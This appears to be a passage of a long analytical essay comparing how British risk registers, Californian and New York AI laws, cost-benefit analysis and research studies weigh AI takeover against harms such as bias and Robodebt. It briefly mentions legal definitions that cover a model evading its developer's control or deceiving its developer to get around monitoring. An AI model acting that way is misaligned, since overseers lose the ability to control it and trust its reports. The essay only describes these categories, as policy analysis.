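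The scale also doesn't account for how deaths are distributed, so two hundred deaths score 3 wherever they occur. If they were spread evenly across Britain, each person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 350,000. If they all occurred in one community of 20,000, each member's chance would be 1 in 100.

Officials collect information about which vulnerable groups a disaster would hit hardest, partly because equality law requires public bodies to consider this. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes a group of experts who reviewed only these effects on vulnerable groups. But the information is qualitative and sits outside the seven scored areas, so it can improve an emergency plan but doesn't move a risk up the grid. For example, the 2026 guide explains that poor people and tenants often can't afford flood defences or lack permission to install them, and that emergency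 services give priority to people at risk of being hit disproportionately.

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in 2017, most of them from ethnic minorities. Residents had complained about fire safety beforehand. On deaths alone the fire would score 3, but the 2025 register gives "major fire" an overall impact of 2 and a likelihood below 1 per cent. That rating is a poor guide to the danger to people in a badly clad tower, though it may be a fair estimate for the country as a whole. The minister Pat McFadden wrote in his foreword that Grenfell and Covid-19 had shown Britain to be less prepared than it should have been, and that the government was now listening to people "whose voices too often go unheard".

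### AI as a chronic risk

AI does not appear as a separate risk on the grid because the register covers *acute* risks, events that may need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or people's way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks, including climate change and fraud. Officials thought probability estimates would work less well for problems this persistent and interconnected, so they reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks could affect one another.

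The entry on AI includes both ethics and safety harms. It describes biased outputs that lead to unfair decisions and could especially harm vulnerable groups, and it mentions the possible use of advanced AI to design biological weapons. "Disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons" is also a separate chronic risk.

In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next national register would include loss of control. He replied that AI was already in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and that the technology department kept a separate AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios. AI was still classed as a chronic risk when the new edition of the national register appeared in July. But officials have to show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, and the 2026 guide says that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

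In this system, neither takeover nor bias has a score that anyone can compare with a flood's. The classification suits bias better than takeover, because a sudden loss of control would surely be an emergency, while a biased hiring model would never need an emergency response, however many years employers used it. It would also be hard to write a reasonable worst-case scenario for bias, since the harm doesn't happen on a particular date.

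### Casualty thresholds in California and New York

American states have used a simpler method for the most advanced AI models. Legislators choose a number of casualties, and a risk counts if it could plausibly reach that number. The text of California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* by several conditions, all of which must hold:

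- The model took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train.
- There is a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- All of this harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

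Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks.

New York's legislature first set a higher limit than California's in its RAISE Act, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed this difference when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. She signed amendments in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The bill text published by the New York State Senate uses California's figure of more than 50 people, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

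An earlier version of SB 53 also seems to have used 100, judging by an analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It is hard to think of a discovery about AI that would justify 50 but not 100. The figure looks more like a compromise over how much to regulate, though such compromises can be useful, as speed limits are.

A casualty count is fair to poor people in one respect, because 51 farm workers count for as much as 51 executives. But an incident that killed all 50 residents of a village would fall just short of the limit, even though a whole community would be lost.

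The property condition treats rich and poor less equally. To cause more than $1 billion in damage, an AI-run cyberattack would have to destroy just over 1,000 homes worth $1 million each, or more than 10,000 homes worth $100,000 each. The cost column in Britain's register has the same effect, since identical floods do more expensive damage in rich districts.

The Californian reporting rules apply to some much smaller events. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably have to qualify under the deception clause. A wrongful arrest after a false face match would not qualify, because the software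 did not escape anyone's control.

Other safety regulators have combined a threshold for large accidents with a limit on the risk to any one person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, treated an accident that would kill 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. It also proposed that an industrial hazard should not expose any member of the public to a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. The second limit protects a family living beside a chemical works even if they have no neighbours. A law on face matching could similarly limit the false-match rate for whichever group the software falsely matches most often.

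### Many small harms: Australia's Robodebt scheme

The single-incident condition excludes harms that happen to one person at a time. Such harms can become large, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly accused people of owing the government money.

The scheme relied on *income averaging*. It took someone's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A\$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits, and correctly reported that she was earning nothing. Averaging gave her an income of A\$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work, so she appeared to have hidden earnings and to owe money.

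Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government raised A\$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A\$4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it counts them differently.

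Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out that many of the people affected by Robodebt were poor, and that their income support often left them below the poverty line. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the government's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Some should have been exempt or had extra help, but the markers on their files had lapsed. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it until 2019.

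The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including one that the benefits agency design its policies mainly around the people they are meant to serve.

Robodebt automated sums that a clerk could have done with a calculator, and laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover it.

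California's definition would probably not cover the same mistakes even if a frontier model had made them. The losses totaled more than US\$1 billion, but no single loss came close to that amount, as with the hiring model that costs a million women $1,000 each. A lawyer could try to argue that one faulty rule was one incident, but sending someone an unfounded bill is also not clearly among the kinds of conduct the law lists.

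Britain's register could in principle rate such a scandal as more serious. The money would score only 3, since A\$1.73 billion was about £900 million. But officials count mental illness among casualties, and the top band for casualties starts above 2,000. If 1 in every 200 of Robodebt's victims became ill from the stress, that would be about 2,000 people. However, the register is for emergencies, and there was no particular day when Robodebt would have led anyone to call the emergency services.

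Such harms could arguably be left to other laws. People who receive false debts can go to a tribunal or join a class action, which eventually worked in Australia, while no court could repair the damage from an engineered epidemic. But people who can't pay a false debt usually can't afford a long lawsuit, and the Australian scheme ran for more than four years before a federal court found it unlawful.

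### Cost-benefit analysis

*Cost-benefit analysis* has no such difficulty with small harms, because analysts convert every effect of a policy into money and add up the results. This requires a price for reducing the risk of death, which economists call the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose workers accept an extra $1,300 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying. Ten thousand such workers would receive $13 million between them, and on average one of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore

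$$\frac{\$1{,}300}{1/10{,}000} = \$13 \text{ million}$$

American agencies have used figures of about this size in recent years. The figure measures how people trade money against small risks of death, not what anyone would accept in return for certain death. California's definition of catastrophic risk implies a figure of the same order, since $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million each.

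Poor people will usually accept less money for the same risk, because they need the money more. If analysts used a separate value of life for each income group, a policy that saved poor people's lives would look less worthwhile. Agencies generally avoid this by using one average value for everyone.

Money losses have no comparable protection. In an ordinary analysis, a dollar counts the same whoever loses it. Every dollar the government collected through Robodebt from someone who didn't owe it would be a loss to that person and an equal gain to taxpayers, so the two would cancel out. An analyst would find that the scheme had done no harm apart from its administrative costs and the distress it caused.

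*Distributional weights* are one way to fix this. They make a gain or loss count for more when it falls on a poorer person:

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{group's income}}\right)^{e}$$

The exponent $e$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If $e$ is 0, every dollar counts equally. If $e$ is 1, halving someone's income doubles the weight. At half the median income and $e = 1.4$, the weight is $2^{1.4}$, so a dollar counts about 2.6 times. The table compares this value of $e$ with a slightly lower one that the British Treasury has used:

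| Group's income | Weight if $e = 1.3$ | Weight if $e = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the median | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Half the median | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| The median | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Suppose that all of Robodebt's victims lived on half the median income, that taxpayers lived on the median, and that the government collected the whole A\$1.73 billion. With $e = 1.4$, the victims' loss counts as about A\$4.6 billion and the taxpayers' gain as A\$1.7 billion. With this weighting, a scheme that seemed almost harmless has a net cost of about A\$2.8 billion.

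In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, to allow agencies to use weights without requiring them to. The revision recommended 1.4 for $e$. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. Under that version, analysts describe separately who gains and who loses, but have no recommended weights for combining the two.

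The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending, sets out similar weights with $e$ at 1.3. It advises analysts who apply them to show the unweighted result as well. That seems sensible, because the choice of $e$ is partly a moral judgement, and readers should be able to see whether the case for a project depends on it.

Many economists object that weights can justify waste. At a weight of 2.6, a project that costs middle-income taxpayers $2.50 to give a poor person $1 appears worthwhile, even though the government could have given that person more by transferring the money directly. These economists would rather choose the most efficient projects and help poor people through taxes and benefits. This works only if somebody actually pays the compensation. It is also a less convincing answer for Robodebt, where the benefits system itself took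 the money.

Analysts also have to be careful about applying weights to deaths. If they already value every life equally and then multiply the value of a poor person's life by 2.6, they will count it as worth more than twice a middle-income person's. Some people may want that result, but analysts should choose it deliberately.

Weights based on income don't account for whether someone was harmed because of race or sex. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match, would get a weight of 1 if he earned the median income. An analyst could assign a dollar value to his thirty hours in a cell, but the value would be the same if the police had chosen him at random. The method can show that a harm fell mainly on poor people, but not that officials treated someone unfairly.

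### Whether officials protect some groups less

Even a fair method could protect people unfairly if officials apply it unevenly. Nobody has good long-term evidence about this for AI. Pollution is the closest well-studied case. American researchers have spent decades examining who lives near it and how strictly the government enforces the law there.

For its 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, the Environmental Protection Agency had about 75 of its managers and experts compare 31 environmental problems. They rated indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, among the more serious dangers, and hazardous waste sites as less serious. In opinion polls, the public ranked them roughly the other way round, and the agency's spending followed public concern more closely than it followed the experts' estimates.

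As with the survey research on white men's low estimates of risk, this disagreement doesn't by itself show which side is mistaken, though people often cite it as proof that the public misjudges risk. Radon is spread thinly across millions of homes, while a waste site endangers the people who live around it. A ranking by total harm will favour work on radon even if a few families beside a dump face far greater danger than anyone else. The EPA's experts deliberately left out whether risks were voluntary or fairly distributed, so their ranking could not reflect a neighbour's objection that she bore more than her share of the risk.

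The report is also evidence that officials do not ignore every harm that falls on a few people. Waste sites got a great deal of money, perhaps because people living nearby organised and Congress listened.

Five years later the *National Law Journal* published "Unequal Protection", an investigation of how the EPA treated different communities. Its reporters found that fines in federal pollution cases under hazardous waste law averaged about $336,000 in the areas with the largest white populations and about $55,000 in those with the largest minority populations. Across all the federal environmental laws they examined, the gap was much smaller, at 46 per cent.

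Mark Atlas challenged the finding in his 2001 article "Rush to Judgment". He analysed penalties statistically, accounting for differences between the cases, and found no evidence that fines were lower in minority or poor areas. The adjustment matters because fines vary enormously. A few very large ones can raise the average for a whole group of neighbourhoods, and a company that poisoned a river should pay more than one that filed a form late, wherever they are. Atlas's approach was the better test of whether the EPA punished similar violations differently, but it could not show whether inspectors looked equally hard for violations in every area.

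The evidence for unequal exposure is much stronger. In their 2019 review, "Environmental Justice: The Economics of Race, Place, and Pollution", Spencer Banzhaf, Lala Ma and Christopher Timmins found that poor people and racial minorities in the United States tend to live with more pollution. They considered discrimination by officials as one explanation, but companies may also build where land and labour are cheap, and pollution may lower rents, which attracts people who can't afford to live elsewhere.

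General rules that don't mention inequality can also reduce it. A 2023 paper by Janet Currie, John Voorheis and Reed Walker found that the gap between Black and white Americans' exposure to fine particles had narrowed considerably since 2000, and that the Clean Air Act was a major cause. The act limits how polluted the air in each area can be, so the dirtiest places have to improve most, and Black Americans were more likely to live in those places. A limit on total emissions might not have helped the same people.

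The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a face-matching system has no fixed location and its mistakes are harder to measure than smoke. But it gives a reason to separate the question of whether people face unequal danger from the question of whether officials care less about some of them. Unequal false-match rates would be evidence of unequal danger, but would not show that officials care less about the victims. To show that, one would need to compare how officials respond to similar failures that hurt different groups.

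### Catastrophes that officials also neglect

Governments often fail to prepare well even for disasters that threaten everybody, so they don't neglect only the dangers that fall on people with little influence. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that have made specific proposals for pandemic preparedness since the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Governments never carried out most of the proposals.

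Britain was underprepared for Covid-19, but not because it had ranked the risk too low. The government had long identified a pandemic as one of the most serious risks to the country, though before 2023 it based its planning scenario on an illness like influenza. In the 2026 register, a pandemic again has the highest impact score, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years.

Cost-benefit analysis does not explain the neglect either. Preparation at the $2 per person a year that international experts have recommended would cost Britain about £500 million over five years. If another pandemic killed 200,000 people there, somewhat fewer than Covid-19 did, and preventing each death is worth about £2 million, the loss would be £400 billion. At a 5 per cent chance, the bottom of the register's range, the expected loss is £20 billion. The preparation would be worth its price if it prevented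 about 3 per cent of the deaths, before counting any benefit to schools or the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because people in the field have no habit of modelling catastrophes. Markets handle everyday attacks fairly well, since companies can estimate their likely losses and pay to reduce them. But Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has warned that losses from an attack on much of the internet could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and it does not cover severe state-backed attacks.

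Governments can neglect a danger for different reasons. They may put off preparing for a pandemic because the last one was long ago. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people get used to slow damage because they see it every day. Ministers can also hear complaints and dismiss them, as they did with Robodebt's victims.

Disasters that threaten everyone still harm some people more than others. In his foreword to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, McFadden wrote that long neglect of public services and widespread inequality had undoubtedly made Covid-19's impact worse. If he is right, a government that ranks pandemics first has a reason to care about inequality even if its only aim is to reduce total deaths.

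## Whether the two research communities are separate and compete for attention

Many people in AI ethics argue that talk of takeover draws attention, money and officials' time away from people whom AI is already harming. They doubt that their field and AI safety can coexist as easily as pandemic preparation and work on inequality, which a government can pursue at the same time because it has many departments and a large budget. They treat safety and ethics researchers as two separate groups with rival interests. Two recent studies tried to measure how separate the groups are by analysing thousands of papers.

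### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They called a paper pure safety if all the keywords it matched were on the safety list, pure ethics if all were on the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all of each author's papers. Then they drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper.

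Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of the links stay within one field. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent lead to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. So for every link between the fields there are about 2.77 links within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318). The share that stays within a field is therefore

$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} = 0.831$$

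About 17% of co-authorship links are between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, nearly half of the links would cross between the fields, so the gap looks large.

But 51 per cent of the authors in this network have mixed output, and the calculation above reaches the published figure without giving them a separate category. By Roytburg and Miller's definition, someone who works exclusively on safety has written only pure safety papers, and someone who works exclusively on ethics has written only pure ethics papers. Those two people can't have written a paper together, so every link between the fields must involve at least one mixed author. Roytburg and Miller therefore can't be right to describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. They presumably assigned each mixed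 author to the field that matched more of the author's keywords, so some of the links "within safety" may join two people who also work on ethics.

The method also makes co-authors look more alike than they are. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper counts towards both of their labels, and for someone with only two papers it may be half the evidence. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors and recalculating. Shuffling removes this built-in similarity along with any real similarity between co-authors, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1 per cent comes from the method. A fairer method would label each pair of authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

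The keywords can also mislabel papers. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "facial recognition". A paper on how to explain a loan decision could therefore count as safety, and one on testing face-matching software as mixed. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords missed a fifth of the ethics papers and wrongly matched more than half of the non-ethics papers. The language model later removed most of the irrelevant papers, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions each agreed with at least 109. But the labels on the remaining papers still came from the keywords.

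Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appear on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that lead from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With the field labels randomly shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of this concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network have many co-authors, whatever their field.

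The researchers also concluded that contact between the fields is fragile, because removing the 100 best-connected people eliminated the chains through the top 1 per cent of authors. The same happened in both randomised networks they used for comparison.

They also counted how many pairs of researchers can reach each other through five links or fewer, and the result is more surprising. They could connect 23.6 per cent of safety pairs, 16.9 per cent of cross-field pairs and only 15 per cent of ethics pairs. With random labels, they would have expected to connect 21.5 per cent of cross-field pairs, so the fields are somewhat separate. But at this distance an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, which suggests that ethics is a loose collection of small groups rather than a single camp.

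The study also leaves out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on takeover appears. Many of its safety papers are probably about making ordinary models more reliable, so its findings may not apply to people who fear takeover. It shows that authors at these conferences tend to write with others in their own field, and that about half of the regular authors do some work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller presented it at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together. They noticed that even this conference's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

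### Whether papers discuss the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tried to distinguish indifference between the two fields from hostility. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

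OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two measures. *Engagement* is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and *integration* is how far it combines the concerns of both. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. Papers with two low scores were "disengaged", and papers with two high scores were "bridging". High engagement with low integration counted as "radical confrontation". Low engagement with high integration counted as "compartmentalized coexistence", in which a paper covers both sets of concerns without examining the disagreement.

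| Category | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

The total is slightly below 3,555 because the full text of 19 papers was not online.

The label "disengaged" is harsher than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper about the internal circuits of a language model, with no reason to mention hiring, gets the same label as a paper that avoids the subject on purpose. Many disengaged papers also mention the other field in passing. About 40 per cent of all safety papers refer to ethics at least once, and 25 per cent of ethics papers refer to safety.

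The 95.4 per cent figure also lacks a baseline. Most papers on heart disease probably don't discuss the priorities of cancer research, and people don't take that as a sign that the two fields are divided. To show that safety and ethics are unusually far apart, researchers would need the same scores for other pairs of neighbouring fields.

The model's scores are not very reliable either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare categories. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where the scores differed, and changed their own scores when convinced. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human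 scores were no longer independent of the model's.

The check included only 100 papers from the disengaged group. Even if the model had classified all of them correctly, a sample that small could not rule out a 3 per cent error rate. That rate would mean about 100 missed papers, a lot compared with the 163 in the rare categories. Well over 90 per cent of papers would still be disengaged, but the rare categories could look quite different.

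Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers. This comparison rests on 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, but the difference is too large to be likely by chance. It fits with the public statements of ethics researchers who regard takeover as a fantasy. It may also reflect who writes for each field. Ethics conferences publish philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, whose work includes criticising other people's assumptions. Engineers who think fairness research is misguided are more likely to say so on social media than in a paper.

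Not everything in this category is hostile, either. One of the examples is the argument that fears of losing control depend on a level of competence that deployed systems often lack. A safety researcher could disagree with that argument and still find it worth answering.

### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. Papers in both fields study models whose reasoning nobody can follow, tests that don't measure what they are meant to, and systems that fail when real conditions differ from their training data. They also address weak governance and deliberate misuse. One of the two researchers sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts, without an independent check, so the exact counts matter less than the list of shared concerns.

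The most striking overlap is in work on learning what people value and building it into a system. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers address moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Bridging and confrontational papers disagree about how to approach it. A bridging paper might use a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study whose values the model ends up with, while a confrontational paper might question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

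The two fields rarely engage with each other on engineering. A fifth of the disengaged papers are about making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers are. Papers that engage with the other field often mention discrimination as a risk, but they seem less likely than disengaged papers to offer a method for reducing it. They mostly discuss values and governance, which people can debate without changing how they build models.

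Some of the gaps have practical consequences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups. A safety team could correctly count such a method as a success while an ethics team correctly recorded a new harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematically studying how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is hurt when they conflict.

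They found only six papers from the three rare categories on the collective behaviour of many AI systems. Yet the problem arises in both fields, such as when agents work together or when many employers use the same hiring model.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Shared research problems don't prevent competition for attention. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses extreme risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how talk of catastrophe is supposed to distract from present harms: catastrophe "sells too well", and algorithmic bias and lost privacy look trivial next to the end of humanity.

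*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each causal step in the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, the talk does this by increasing hype about AI and investment in it. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment instead, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that anyone cared less about bias.

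The part of the claim about ordinary people is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are in the next ten years, and how large an impact each would have.

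The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from the immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group. The table shows what happened to those ratings. The last column is adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

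| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five of the six changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The decrease, in the second experiment, is the best evidence for distraction. People who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.42.

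The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes also said in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false.

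Reading five headlines once is very different from seeing years of news coverage. Also, someone who gives extinction a 9 can still give bias a 9, so distraction would show up better where people have to choose between harms. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank harms and gave some a petition to sign, but the results in the main article are all ratings.

A much smaller survey had a similar result. A participant in an AI Safety Fundamentals course asked students about safety and ethics issues, varying which came first, to test whether thinking about a global catastrophe made them care less about bias. Among the 82 respondents, the order did not reduce concern about bias, support for policies against it, or support for funding research on it. It did not reduce the corresponding attitudes to safety either.

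Students who answered the safety questions first were more supportive of policies against bias. This was the only clear effect among roughly six comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. Students who worried more about safety also tended to worry more about bias, with a modest correlation of 0.28. These results are consistent with the Zurich experiments but add little to them, because a sample this small could easily miss a moderate distraction effect.

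### What the public worries about

In the autumn of 2026, when takeover was constantly in the news, American polls showed no sign that talk of extinction had crowded out other concerns. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Fewer gave the same importance to innovation or to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

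People worry more about others misusing AI than about AI itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using it to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, reports that most respondents feared AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more feared deliberate misuse.

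How much views on AI differ by age and party depends on the question. CBS News found that views didn't closely follow either, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

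These results compare takeover with unemployment and misuse, not with biased policing or hiring. Breakdowns by party and age also don't show whether people who are more likely to be falsely matched by facial recognition have different priorities. A pollster could learn much more by asking Black and white Americans to choose between spending to prevent wrongful arrests and spending to prevent loss of control of AI than by asking again whether each is important.

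It is also doubtful that warnings of catastrophe attract too much attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would move 1,063 people to act. Messages about jobs and children worked best, and messages about existential risk worked worst in every demographic group. Some of the researchers work for campaign organisations, which have an interest in messages that mobilise people. Still, a campaign against extinction risk that followed their advice would focus on present harms.

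### Money and access to officials

Distraction could happen among funders and officials even if it doesn't affect the public, because people can worry about two problems at once, while money spent on one isn't available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

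The studies of published papers don't settle whether the two fields compete for attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave out funding and lobbying, though they think these may be the main causes of confrontation between the fields. Roytburg and Miller's figures show that research on one side can grow without the other shrinking. The combined number of safety and ethics papers at their 12 conferences rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and over the whole period the two fields produced almost equal numbers of pure papers.

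Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues looked at institutions more directly in a 2024 article in *First Monday*, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety". They describe a well-funded community that grows through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence decisions whether or not the public shares their fears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that hardly anyone has studied the ethics community in the same way, so it is difficult to tell how unusual this is.

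In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A congressional office has only a few people who deal with technology. If one of them came through a programme funded by donors who worry about human extinction, that may affect which experts the office calls, even if the fellow is fair.

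AI ethics has wealthy supporters too. In November 2023, when public discussion of extinction risk was more intense than it had ever been, the White House announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had committed more than $200 million to work on AI that protects rights, democracy and workers. In October 2025, another group of ten foundations promised $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI. By comparison, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through a call for technical safety research in early 2025. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show which field is richer, but they make it hard to argue that fear of takeover has eliminated philanthropic funding for other work on AI.

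A grant for research on takeover takes money from work on bias only if the donor was willing to fund that work. Many donors who support research on takeover come from effective altruism and might otherwise have paid for malaria nets or pandemic preparation. In that case, safety research competes mainly with global health. It is more likely to compete with ethics research within a university department, or within a government research council that has one budget for "responsible AI".

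Competition for attention is also likely wherever officials have a fixed agenda. Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. The complaint is unfair to the edition they cite but fits the next one better. The later edition and the British institute both dropped bias while keeping loss of control.

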